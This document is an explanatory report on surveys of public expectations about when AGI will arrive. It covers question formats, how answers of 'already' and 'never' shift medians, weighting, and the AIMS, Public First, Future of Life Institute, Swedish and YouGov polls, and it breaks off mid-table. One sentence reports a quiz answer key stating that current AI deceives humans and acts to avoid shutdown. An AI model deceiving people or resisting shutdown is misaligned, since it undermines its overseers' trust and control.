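# What polls show the public expects about when AGI will arrive

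## How do pollsters ask the public when AGI will arrive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Computer scientists have forecast its arrival for decades, and since 2018 pollsters have also asked the public about it in a few surveys, mainly in the United States, Britain and Sweden. The best known is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, which the Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, began in 2021.

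People who study AGI forecasts call an expectation about when it will arrive a timeline. Public timelines are harder to measure than support for a political party, because pollsters and respondents may have different events in mind. Many respondents also don't give a date, because they think AGI is already here, think it will never come, or don't know.

### The milestones

Pollsters ask about several milestones besides AGI. One is human-level AI, which is about as capable as a person. Another is superintelligence, which is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Academic researchers often prefer to ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that match or beat humans at nearly all tasks, though the exact threshold varies by survey. The AIMS researchers also ask about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have positive and negative experiences, and treat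 sentience as separate from capability.

Experts do not agree on what would count as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that some commentators deny AGI can ever exist, while Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. More evidence does not necessarily settle such disagreements. When a research team claimed in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely accepted the team's description of what the model did but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). The same paper notes that leading AI companies use working definitions suited to their own plans. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), much of the disagreement over whether AGI is here, near or possible arises because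 people use different definitions without saying so.

"Human-level" is not a clear standard, because people differ enormously in what they can do, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to count or how to add them up. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that the phrase has no well-defined reference point. The phrase can also mean either thinking as well as humans or thinking in the way humans do, and *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) treats these as logically independent.

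Survey respondents seem to disagree about what counts as human-level AI. In a March 2023 poll, Public First (2023) asked US adults what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, and let them choose several answers. Some 47% chose holding a conversation, 45% feeling emotions and 40% discovering a new scientific idea. Chatbots could already hold a conversation by then, so a respondent using that test could reasonably say that human-level AI had arrived, while one who required feelings could reasonably say it never would.

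Pollsters can try to close this gap by defining the term. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *High-level machine intelligence*, told respondents that HLMI exists when machines can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. They say an earlier survey of AI researchers used a stricter definition, which required machines to beat all humans at all tasks. YouGov used an even looser one in a December 2023 article on British opinion for a general audience, describing a superintelligence as AI more intelligent than the average human. The term usually means something far more capable.

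Pollsters can instead leave the terms undefined. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) did this in a one-off supplement to AIMS, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, because they wanted reactions to the words "AGI", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" themselves. This avoids imposing a researcher's concept on people who do not share it, but an answer of "five years" does not show what the respondent expects to happen by then.

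### Four question formats

The most direct way is to ask for a number of years. Pauketat and colleagues asked respondents how many years from now they thought "the first artificial general intelligence will be created", prefacing the question with "If you had to guess". They then repeated the question for human-level AI and for superintelligence. Analysts can rank the answers or plot their distribution, but they can't tell how confident respondents are. Someone who types "10" may hold a firm view or may have picked a round number. Because respondents count from the day of the interview, "five years" also refers to a different calendar year in each wave of a repeated survey. Researchers have to handle "never" separately, since it isn't a number of years.

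A second format offers date ranges. Public First asked when an AI ("either a computer program or a robot") "that is as smart as a human" was "likely to be first developed". Respondents could say that this had already happened, or choose 2023–2029, a later decade up to 2069, 2070–2099, 2100–2199, after 2200, "never" or "don't know". Ranges are easier to answer than an open box, and this list had an option for every kind of opinion. The results are less precise, though, because an analyst can place the middle answer in a decade but not in a year.

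In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, the Swedish researchers Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) first asked whether progress in AI would one day produce machines able to do every kind of job as well as people can. Only respondents who said it would were then asked when, choosing from six periods that ranged from less than one year to more than 20 years. The first question shows how many people doubt that such machines will ever exist. But the second doesn't distinguish people who expect them in 25 years from people who expect them in 300, and it has no option for people who think they already exist.

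A third format fixes the dates and asks for probabilities. After giving their definition, Zhang and Dafoe asked "how likely is it that high-level machine intelligence will exist in 10 years", and then the same for 20 and 50 years (*Appendix B*). Unlike the first two formats, this one lets respondents express doubt, for example by giving 30% for ten years and 80% for fifty instead of naming a single date. The drawback is that converting these probabilities into a timeline requires a model. Zhang and Dafoe fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, through each respondent's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. A gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so the method in effect assumes that HLMI will eventually arrive and can't exactly represent the view that it never will.

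The fourth format leaves out dates. On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how likely they thought it was that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people". Someone who expects this next year and someone who expects it in two centuries can both answer "very likely", so the question measures whether respondents believe AI will surpass people but gives almost no information about when. The only answer that indicates timing is the option for people who think AI is already more intelligent. When Pauketat and colleagues reused the question, they combined "already" with the "likely" answers, which hid even that information. The format is mainly useful for tracking opinion over time, as YouGov asked the question again in March 2024.

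### Medians, and what to do with "already" and "never"

Researchers usually summarise timelines with the median, the middle answer when all answers are put in order. A single answer of "1,000 years" can pull the mean, or ordinary average, far from what most people said, but it barely changes the median. The median can also account for answers of "never", which have no numerical value but can be ranked last.

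Pollsters must still choose which respondents to put in the line. In an invented example, 100 people say how many years away AGI is. Twenty say it already exists, 22 say 2 years, 14 say 5 years, 14 say 10 years, 10 say 30 years and 20 say never.

| Who counts (invented data) | People | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with "already" as zero and "never" as the longest answer | 100 | 5 years |
| Everyone except "never" | 80 | 2 years |
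| Everyone except "already" | 80 | 10 years |
| Neither "already" nor "never" | 60 | 5 years |

With all 100 people in line, the 50th and 51st both said 5 years. Without the 20 who said "never", the middle shifts to the 40th and 41st people, who both said 2 years. Without the "already" group as well, the median returns to 5 years. The median changes only because each row counts different people. The first median of 5 years covers the whole sample, while the second covers only people who think AGI is still to come.

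Excluding people who answer "never" either makes the median forecast earlier or leaves it unchanged. Pauketat and colleagues exclude them from the AIMS medians, which may therefore be earlier than if those answers were counted. Fors Connolly and colleagues kept "never" in their percentages because they considered it a legitimate opinion about timing.

The typical date a poll reports can depend on whether it counts people who say AGI has already arrived. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), Public First's report on its poll, gives the typical expectation as 2023–2029 in the summary but 2030–2039 in the main text. The report doesn't explain the difference, but its published table, excluding "don't know" answers, gives the earlier range if "already" answers are included and the later one if they are not.

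### Weights and margins of error

Poll results reflect the public's views only if the respondents resemble the public. To get a nationally representative sample, researchers recruit and weight respondents to match the adult population on traits such as age, sex, education and income. Weighting makes some respondents count more than others. If a sample has too few young men, for example, each young man in it gets a weight above one. A common procedure called raking adjusts the weights one trait at a time, repeating until the totals for every trait match the census.

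The margin of error describes how far a poll's percentage might be from the true figure because of who happened to be sampled. For a percentage *p* and a sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 US adult citizens, that gives 2.9 points when *p* is 50%. YouGov reports 3.8 points because its weights ranged from 0.052 to 5.115, and weights that uneven reduce the poll's precision to that of roughly 650 equally weighted people. The AIMS supplement needed much lighter weighting, so its 1,099 respondents gave the same precision as 1,082 equally weighted people. Larger samples reduce the margin, but slowly. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults, nearly five times as many as YouGov, and reported a margin of 1.6 points.

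These margins apply to percentages. A median in years has its own range of error, which depends on how tightly the answers cluster around the middle. In the invented example, with only 100 respondents, sampling error alone could put the median anywhere from 2 to 10 years. With 1,000 respondents answering in the same proportions, that range would shrink to a single value, 5 years. Dropping the "never" answers would still lower the median from 5 years to 2.

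The margin of error also doesn't cover every problem with the sample. Its formula assumes a random draw from the population, but YouGov selects respondents from a panel of people who signed up to take surveys. The Swedish team of Fors Connolly and colleagues did draw a random sample, of 4,046 people, but only about a quarter responded, and the team warns that those who did may have been more interested in AI than those who did not. Weighting corrects for such differences only to the extent that they are related to traits like age and education.

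The wording of the question may matter more than any of this. A 2023 survey of AI researchers described full automation in two ways, as machines outperforming humans at every task and as machines able to take over every occupation. The dates by which researchers saw a 50% chance of each were almost 70 years apart. Fors Connolly and colleagues, who cite this survey, think their Swedish question may have made respondents more sceptical because it resembled the second description. A larger sample would not reduce this kind of effect.

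### When people are not sure

Many people have never thought about when AGI might arrive. If the questionnaire has no "not sure" option, they have to guess or leave the question blank. The Swedish questionnaire had no such option, and 88 of the 1,026 respondents neither ruled out machines that could do every job nor gave a date for them. Researchers can't tell from the data which answers were guesses and which were considered views. People who guess might pick a round number of years, or choose "will not happen" as the safer reply, so it is hard to know which way guessing skews the results. Pauketat and colleagues mention a "not sure" answer for some of their yes-or-no questions but not for the three timeline questions, where the phrase "If you had to guess" encourages undecided people to give a number.

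Guesses can change a median a lot. Suppose that in the invented example, 10 of the 22 people who said 2 years were guessing and would have ticked "not sure" if the poll had offered it. Without them, the median among people who didn't answer "never" rises from 2 years to 5.

Pollsters who offer a "don't know" option must decide how to handle the people who choose it. In the Public First poll they were 17% of the sample, including 25% of those aged 65 and over but only 5% of those aged 18 to 24. Dropping them therefore tilts the remaining sample towards the young and undoes part of the weighting. Zhang and Dafoe, in *Appendix A*, kept them in and assigned them the weighted average of the other answers. About 13% of their respondents chose "I don't know" on the ten-year question. Because so many people were assigned the same value near the middle, that value became the published median.

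## What did the AIMS surveys find?

AIMS is mainly a study of how Americans think AI systems should be treated, and the questions about timing are a small part of it. The Sentience Institute has run three main waves, in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and a one-off supplement in 2023. In the main waves, the researchers asked when AI would become sentient. Only the supplement included questions about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, so the best-known AIMS figures come from 1,099 adults surveyed between May and July 2023. The median estimate was two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence.

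| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Effective sample | Timeline questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main 2021 | Nov–Dec 2021 | 1,232 | 942 | Sentient AI |
| Main 2023 | Apr–May 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 | Sentient AI |
| Supplement 2023 | May–Jul 2023 | 1,099 | 1,082 | AGI, human-level AI, superintelligence |
| Main 2024, Ipsos and other panels | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,099 | 1,023 | Sentient AI |
| Main 2024, Prolific | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,510 | 1,269 | Sentient AI |

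The effective sample is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. The supplement and the 2024 Ipsos sample have the same number of respondents but are separate surveys.

### Recruitment and checks

For the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) worked with the market research company Ipsos, which set quotas for age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income. According to the Sentience Institute's *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence*, some groups were hard to recruit. The team raised its target sample size but still couldn't fully match the census on traits such as income and education. Weighting corrected the imbalance but reduced the effective sample size to 942. The later samples came from Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other online panels, and needed much less correction.

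The researchers preregistered their surveys, meaning that they filed their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. This makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results, though it doesn't make vague questions clearer. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, the project's open data set by Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, links to a separate preregistration for each survey up to 2023, and the 2024 wave had one too. The researchers amended the 2021 plan in December of that year, during fieldwork, to reflect the change in sampling. They also predicted the results of that first wave, giving ranges they expected to be right 80% of the time. The public's answers fell inside the range on 53 of 77 items, or 69%.

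The supplement included an attention check, an item that began with a sentence about the history of robotics and ended, "If you read this, respond with 'Agree' for this item." Questions about which AI companies and products people had heard of also included decoys, such as "Talos Systems", to see how many respondents would claim to recognise them. These checks help identify people who are careless or overclaim, but they can't show whether an attentive, honest respondent had any idea what "artificial general intelligence" meant.

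### The AGI question

In all three timeline questions in the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues asked when "the first" AI of the relevant kind would be created, so a single system in one laboratory would count even if nobody outside could use it. This standard is lower than the one in the Swedish survey, which was about machines able to do every kind of job.

The medians leave out everyone who answered "never", but they probably include people who thought the milestone had already arrived. In the main survey that spring, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*) counted "already" as zero years. They most likely did the same in the supplement, since they mention removing only the "never" answers in their note on its medians. If so, the median for people who thought AGI was still to come could be longer than two years.

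The researchers left the three terms undefined because they wanted reactions to the terms themselves. As a result, each median combines forecasts of different events. In the same questionnaire, they defined "robots/AIs", "large language models" and "sentience" to give themselves and the respondents what they called "shared ground". AGI needed a definition at least as much as those terms did. In 2021 the team had left more ordinary terms, such as "welfare" and "moral circle", undefined, and conceded that misunderstanding of them might explain some of the answers.

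The questionnaire may also have suggested a meaning for AGI without stating one. The timeline questions came after a series of items on risk and safety. In one of these, the researchers asked about banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Respondents could infer from this phrase that some AGI is not smarter than humans. Other items concerned human extinction and campaigns to slow AI development, and may have made advanced AI seem close. Everyone saw the risk items first, so the data can't show how much the order affected the answers.

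### Why was AGI expected before human-level AI?

The median for AGI was three years earlier than the median for human-level AI, which is odd because researchers usually use "AGI" to mean something at least roughly as capable as a person. Some people may have been unfamiliar with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" and taken it to mean AI in general, or a modest improvement on ChatGPT. "Human-level" may have set a higher standard. In the Public First poll, many people wanted an AI to feel emotions before they would call it as smart as a human.

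The gap between the medians also doesn't necessarily mean that most respondents expect AGI before human-level AI. Suppose three people answer 1, 2 and 10 years for AGI and, in the same order, 5, 1 and 9 years for human-level AI. The medians are 2 and 5 years, as in AIMS, but two of the three people expect human-level AI first. The same people answered all three AIMS questions, so anyone with the published data could count how many put AGI first.

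Respondents' preference for round numbers can also exaggerate a gap. If few people type 3 or 4, the median jumps from 2 to 5 when the share answering "2 years or less" drops below half. A difference of a few percentage points between two questions could then produce a three-year gap between their medians. The group who answered "never" also differs by question, so the three medians may not describe exactly the same respondents.

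The equal medians for human-level AI and superintelligence don't show that the public expects one to follow immediately after the other. Many respondents could have put superintelligence several years later than human-level AI without changing the median, as long as about half of the answers stayed at five years or less.

### The implied dates

Counted from the dates of the fieldwork, the median answers put AGI between May and July 2025, and both human-level AI and superintelligence between May and July 2028. As of December 2026, the AGI date passed about a year and a half ago, and the other two are about a year and a half away.

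*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the US public expects sentient AI, human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years. For every milestone except sentience, the answers date from mid-2023, so the period they refer to is 2025 to 2028, not 2028 to 2031 as someone reading the paper in 2026 might think.

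Nobody can say whether the public was wrong about AGI, because scoring a forecast requires agreement on what would count as the event. If one respondent who typed "2" in June 2023 was thinking of a machine that can hold a conversation, and another of a machine with feelings, the first forecast was too late and the second was probably too early. If an analyst later chooses a single definition and scores both answers against it, the result depends as much on that definition as on the forecasts.

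AIMS has only one reading for AGI, from 2023, so it can't show a trend. Asking the same question again would at least show whether expectations are changing. If the median were still two years in 2026, the public would still see AGI as close, but the expected date would be three years later than in the 2023 survey. A median of zero would mean that at least half of those who didn't answer "never" thought AGI had already arrived.

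### Sentient AI

AIMS did ask about sentient AI more than once. In the main waves, the researchers asked, "If you had to guess", how many years from now robots or AIs "will be sentient", meaning able to have positive and negative experiences. Pauketat and colleagues report a median of 10 years in 2021 and 5 years in 2023, counting "already" as zero and excluding "never" in both waves. They also say that timelines shortened by three years, which matches the change in the implied dates, from 2031 to 2028, but not the five-year drop in the medians.

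The researchers found that the change in the median sentience timeline between 2021 and 2023 was not statistically significant, and they advise caution about any trend based on two waves. They compared 93 measures between the waves. At the usual 5% threshold, four or five of those would look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter test. Nine measures passed, but the sentience timeline did not. In a short summary of the project, Pauketat and colleagues nevertheless say without qualification that US adults now expect sentient AI "sooner". A real change would not be surprising, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, in November 2022, and respondents in 2023 reported more exposure to stories and information about AI.

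The researchers also changed the instructions between the waves. In 2021 respondents typed 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was. In 2023 these codes were swapped. The researchers call this a minor change and recoded the 2021 answers to match, but recoding can't correct respondents' mistakes. Someone in 2021 who believed that sentient AI already existed might well have typed 0, meaning zero years from now, and the researchers would have recorded that as "never" and left it out of the median. In 2023 the same answer would have counted as zero years. Such mistakes would make the 2021 median too high, so expected timelines would appear to shorten even if nobody had changed their mind.

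It is hard to know how often this happened. In the 2021 survey, 18% of respondents said in answer to a separate question that sentient AI already existed. If all of them had typed 0 by mistake, the reported median would have been roughly the 60th percentile instead of the 50th. The effect was presumably smaller, but it could account for part of the drop from 10 years to 5.

Another question, whose wording stayed the same, gives better evidence that opinion moved. The researchers asked how likely it was that AI would be sentient within the next 100 years. The average answer in 2021 was 60%, according to the Sentience Institute, and the increase by 2023 was one of the nine changes that passed the stricter test. This suggests that people found sentient AI more plausible in 2023 than in 2021, but it doesn't show that they expected it to arrive five years earlier.

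Respondents sounded much less certain when they didn't have to give a number. In 2021, 35% said sentient AI could be possible someday, 24% said it never could be, and 42% were not sure. Yet when asked for a number of years, most people who didn't rule it out gave an answer within 20 years. Pauketat and colleagues note this contrast and conclude that context and framing matter when asking about timelines. The AGI question also began with "If you had to guess", so respondents may have been just as unsure of the answers behind its two-year median.

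These beliefs hardly changed over the next three years. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, 25% did not and 40% were unsure, while 17% said it already existed. The rise of chatbots seems to have persuaded few people who doubted that AI could be sentient.

### Ipsos and Prolific

In 2024 the researchers put the AIMS questions to two samples at the same time. One came from the usual panels led by Ipsos, and the other from Prolific, a website that many academics use to recruit participants. The Prolific sample used the site's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. Even so, Pauketat and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the samples on 82% of the items.

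The Prolific respondents were more liberal, less religious and far more familiar with AI than the Ipsos sample. Among the Prolific respondents, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample, and only 16% reported none of the listed experiences with AI, compared with 48%. Only 0.7% of the Prolific respondents lacked a high school diploma, compared with 10.4% of the Ipsos sample. Just 6% had incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with well over a third in both the Ipsos sample and the census estimates.

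To see whether weighting could fix such problems, as pollsters often hope, the researchers used Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which divides the gap between two groups' averages into a part that measured traits can explain and a part that they can't. The traits included age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. They explained only 4% of the gap in moral concern about AI. On the tendency to see a mind in current AI, the Prolific sample should have scored about 2 points higher than the Ipsos sample based on its traits, on a scale of 0 to 100, but it scored 5 points lower. Adjusting for these traits would therefore have widened that gap.

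These calculations concern moral and social attitudes, so they are only indirect evidence about timelines. The most relevant difference is that 11% of the Prolific sample said that sentient AI already existed, against 17% of the Ipsos sample, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error. Because AIMS counts "already" as zero years, fewer such answers would tend to make the median longer. The gap in familiarity could also affect the median in either direction, since regular users of chatbots might expect faster progress or might be more aware of the faults.

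The 82% figure shows how many answers differed between the two samples, but not by how much. With more than a thousand people in each sample, even small differences can be statistically significant. Some were substantial, though. For example, 66% of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific sample.

The Ipsos sample matched the population on more traits, which is a reason to trust it more. The comparison doesn't prove that the sample was right, because its members had also signed up to take surveys and there is no census of opinions about AI to check them against. A poll about AGI that uses Prolific or another convenience sample, made up of people who are easy to recruit, could get the country's median wrong even if it matches the population on age and sex.

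## What have other polls found?

Besides AIMS, only a few polls have asked the public for dates, and the typical answer varies by poll from about two years to never. The polls differ in country, year, the milestone they describe, and the answer choices they offer.

### The first US forecasts

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI, then based at the University of Oxford. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covered tasks such as asking the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask. They told respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent gave HLMI a 54% chance of existing by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

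The 54% partly reflects how Zhang and Dafoe handled "I don't know" answers, so the spread of answers is more useful. Americans disagreed widely about the next ten years, with a quarter of respondents putting the chance of HLMI by 2028 at 30% or less and a quarter putting it at 70% or more. Few thought HLMI unlikely within fifty years, and three-quarters put the chance by 2068 at 70% or more. When Zhang and Dafoe averaged the answers into a single curve, it reached 50% in 2026, eight years after the survey.

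The sample included 195 people with degrees in computer science or engineering. Their median estimates of the chance that HLMI would exist were 50% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 73% by 2068. They barely differed from everyone else on the first two dates, but they were less sure that HLMI would exist by 2068. A quarter of them gave 50% or less for that date. The group is small, and an engineering degree doesn't make someone an expert on AI.

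Zhang and Dafoe had run a pilot in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. It asked about "human-level AI", defined as computer systems that can operate with the intelligence of an average human being. The median probabilities were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. These were lower than the medians for AI that beats the median human at almost every task, even though that sounds harder to achieve. The two samples differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the definition, but it gives no sign that respondents adjusted their forecasts to the exact threshold.

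### The Future of Life Institute poll

The shortest timelines outside AIMS come from a poll for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

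Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines expert-level AI as "autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals" and match skilled experts at a wide range of tasks. Its examples include carrying out original research without guidance, treating patients as well as specialist doctors do, managing corporate strategy, drafting contracts and learning entirely new skills. It defines superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". For each, respondents could say that it already existed, that it would never be developed or that they were not sure, or choose one of five periods for when it would be developed. The first four periods ended 2, 5, 10 and 20 years ahead, and the last was open-ended.

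The Institute's summary doesn't make clear whether the 49% includes people who chose "already exists". If it does, and if at least 2% of respondents were unsure, the median among the rest was no more than two years for expert-level AI and five for superhuman AI. The AIMS medians for AGI and superintelligence were two and five years, from data collected more than two years earlier. Americans may keep expecting these milestones to be about the same number of years away as time passes, but the two polls' definitions and answer formats differ too much to establish that.

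The descriptions may also have encouraged early dates. Respondents read that several large companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. The descriptions mentioned arguments for and against building such systems, but no doubts about how soon they would arrive. To measure the effect, the pollster, Bryson Gillette, would have had to show some respondents a version without the statements about companies and researchers. Most respondents don't seem to have accepted the claim about months or weeks, since Bryson Gillette reports that few expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. It calls the timeline for superhuman AI "much longer", while the poll's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, calls it "slightly farther off, but still quite soon".

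In a separate question about how the technology would develop, 75% thought expert-level AI would be built and 15% thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. People who did well on a 16-item quiz about what AI can already do were more likely to expect expert-level AI (86%) than people who did badly (59%). Part of this link may come from the quiz itself, because its answer key counts it as true that current AI deceives humans and acts to avoid being shut down, so people who think AI is already powerful would tend to score higher. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 71% expected expert-level AI, slightly below the 75% overall.

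### Public First in the US and Britain

Public First asked when an AI "as smart as a human" would first be developed, without defining the phrase. It polled 2,052 US adults and 2,003 UK adults in March 2023, and repeated the US poll in 2024. The US results hardly changed. Dupont and colleagues report that 55% in the second poll thought human-level AI would arrive by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier.

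These figures almost certainly include people who thought it had already happened. In the 2023 US poll, 28% gave that answer and 17% didn't know, which leaves 55% for all the future dates and "never" combined. In 2024, 28% again said human-level AI already existed. They make up roughly half of the headline figure, which leaves about 27% who expected it to arrive between then and the end of 2039.

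The 28% for 2023 comes from the summary of the US report, whose main text gives 21%. The sentence giving 21% also appears word for word in Dupont and colleagues' UK report, where it fits the other results, so they probably copied it into the US report by mistake. If so, Americans were seven points more likely than Britons to say that human-level AI already existed, a larger difference than sampling error would explain. The median answer was 2023–2029 in the US and 2030–2039 in the UK.

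The US dates stayed put even though the share of Americans who said AI was developing faster than they had expected rose from 42% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Public First (2025) reported similar surprise in a third US poll. The answer options may hide some movement. The ranges are wide, so someone who changed their forecast from 2038 to 2031 would still tick the same box, and someone who already thought in 2023 that human-level AI existed had no earlier answer to move to.

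In 2024 Public First also asked when AI would reach at least ten times human intelligence. About half of respondents expected this by the end of the 2040s, and fewer said it had already happened. There is no agreed scale for measuring "ten times" human intelligence, so the answers mainly show that people expect a gap between AI that equals humans and AI that far exceeds them.

Unlike the Future of Life Institute, Public First didn't publish these results as part of a case for stopping AI. The foreword to its 2024 report is by Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, who wants the US to lead in developing and adopting AI.

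### Sweden

The Swedish survey gives by far the most sceptical results. Between June and October 2024, Fors Connolly and colleagues asked 1,026 people about six possible effects of AI. Two of these were machines able to do all types of jobs as well as humans, and superintelligent machines that humans could not control. The shares below leave out people who gave no usable answer:

| Expected arrival | Machines able to do every job | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
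|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1–5 years | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

The paper's abstract says that Swedes projected AGI "beyond 20 years", but only 5.4% chose that answer. Most said it would never happen. Among the 28% who did expect machines able to do every job, the median falls in the 11–15 year range, or roughly 2035 to 2039, which is close to what Public First found in Britain. The median across all answers is "never", but if the Swedish researchers had dropped the "never" answers, as the AIMS researchers did, they could have reported that the public expects AGI in the late 2030s.

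More Swedes expected an uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines able to do every job. This is odd, because a superintelligence should be able to do most jobs. Respondents may have taken "all types of jobs" literally and thought of work that needs a body or a human presence. They weren't dismissive of AI in general, since 57% expected it to bring major medical breakthroughs within ten years.

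The researchers also sorted respondents into three groups using latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding common patterns across several answers. The optimists (47%) expected medical advances and few harms, and mostly expected better living standards. The ambivalent group (42%) also expected medical advances, but feared mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable AI. The sceptics (11%) expected little change of any kind. The researchers left the question about jobs out of this analysis because they considered the milestone neither good nor bad. An "optimist" here therefore expects good effects, but does not necessarily expect AGI soon.

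Education, gender, age and self-rated knowledge of AI had no significant relationship with the dates people gave for machines able to do every job. But only about 270 people gave such a date, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. People who expected these machines early also tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence early, and this correlation of 0.70 was the clearest pattern.

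### YouGov's questions

YouGov has repeated its question about whether AI will eventually become more intelligent than people, which gives no date. In March 2024, 44% thought this was likely and another 14% said AI already was more intelligent. Two years later, YouGov (2026) again found that 44% thought it likely, while 27% thought it unlikely and 19% were not sure. The share saying AI was already more intelligent fell to 10%. Sampling error could explain most or all of that four-point drop, but there is no sign that two years of rapid progress convinced more Americans that AI is already more intelligent than people.

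YouGov also runs a twice-yearly US tracker about robots. Since January 2021, it has asked whether most robots have already developed higher intelligence than humans, whether robots will be able to do so in the future, or whether they never will. The wording, given in Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), again includes no dates. In an older British YouGov poll on the same subject, 21% thought robots had already overtaken humans, 38% thought they would in time and 20% doubted they ever would.

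The closest YouGov comes to a timeline is a question about how AI will compare with professionals at particular tasks "a decade from now". The table gives the percentage who expected AI to be better, from YouGov for 2023, YouGov (2025) and the 2026 poll. The last column shows how many people in 2026 thought AI was already better.

| Task | In a decade, June 2023 | In a decade, August 2025 | In a decade, spring 2026 | Now, spring 2026 |
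|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 55% | 57% | 45% | 47% |
| Predicting the weather | 46% | 48% | 40% | 33% |
| Creating software | 43% | 44% | 37% | 34% |
| Conducting therapy | 16% | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 16% | 13% | 13% | 10% |

Expectations for the more technical tasks fell between 2025 and 2026. Respondents in 2026 also expected little progress over the next ten years, and none in translation. The order of the questions may be partly responsible. In 2025, respondents answered the question about the next decade first. In 2026, they first rated what AI could do now, and many may have repeated those answers. The fall is therefore weak evidence that Americans have become more doubtful about AI's future.

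The answers to the task question are also hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's result. In August 2025, only 37% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to be at least as good as professionals at running a business in ten years. Less than two months later, 49% of the Institute's respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, after reading a definition that included managing corporate strategy. In the YouGov poll, 26% expected AI to at least equal professionals at making complex ethical decisions, so at most 26% expected it to match them at every task on the list within a decade. The samples differ, but people seem to give earlier dates for an advanced AI described as a whole than for the individual tasks it would have to do.

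### Polls from 2026

Most of the media polls on AI in 2026 concerned its pace, its effects and its present abilities. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1, 65% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. This question doesn't measure when they expect AGI, because a person can want AI to slow down whether they expect AGI in two years or fifty. In the same poll, 17% said AI was better than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% said it was about the same and 43% said it was worse.

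In July, YouGov (2026) asked about separate kinds of reasoning and got answers more favourable to AI. On complex questions, 33% thought AI was better than people and 28% thought it was worse. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better and 18% worse, but on creative questions only 25% thought it was better and 37% worse. Because the wording had changed, the difference from the earlier poll doesn't show that opinion shifted in those few weeks.

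The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll (March 2026) covered trust, including whether people would rely on AI to read medical scans. Neither finding concerns when AGI will arrive. Of the 30 questions YouGov published from its spring 2026 poll, only the one about tasks in a decade refers to a particular time. In 2026, Anthropic asked the public about future dates, but as part of a comparison with its own staff.

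The polls that do give dates for AGI or something close to it are listed below, with AIMS for comparison.

| Poll | Fieldwork | Respondents | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2018 | 2,000 US adults | HLMI, defined | Median probability of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038, 88% by 2068 |
| Public First, US | March 2023 | 2,052 US adults | AI "as smart as a human" | 56% by the end of the 2030s, including 28% "already" |
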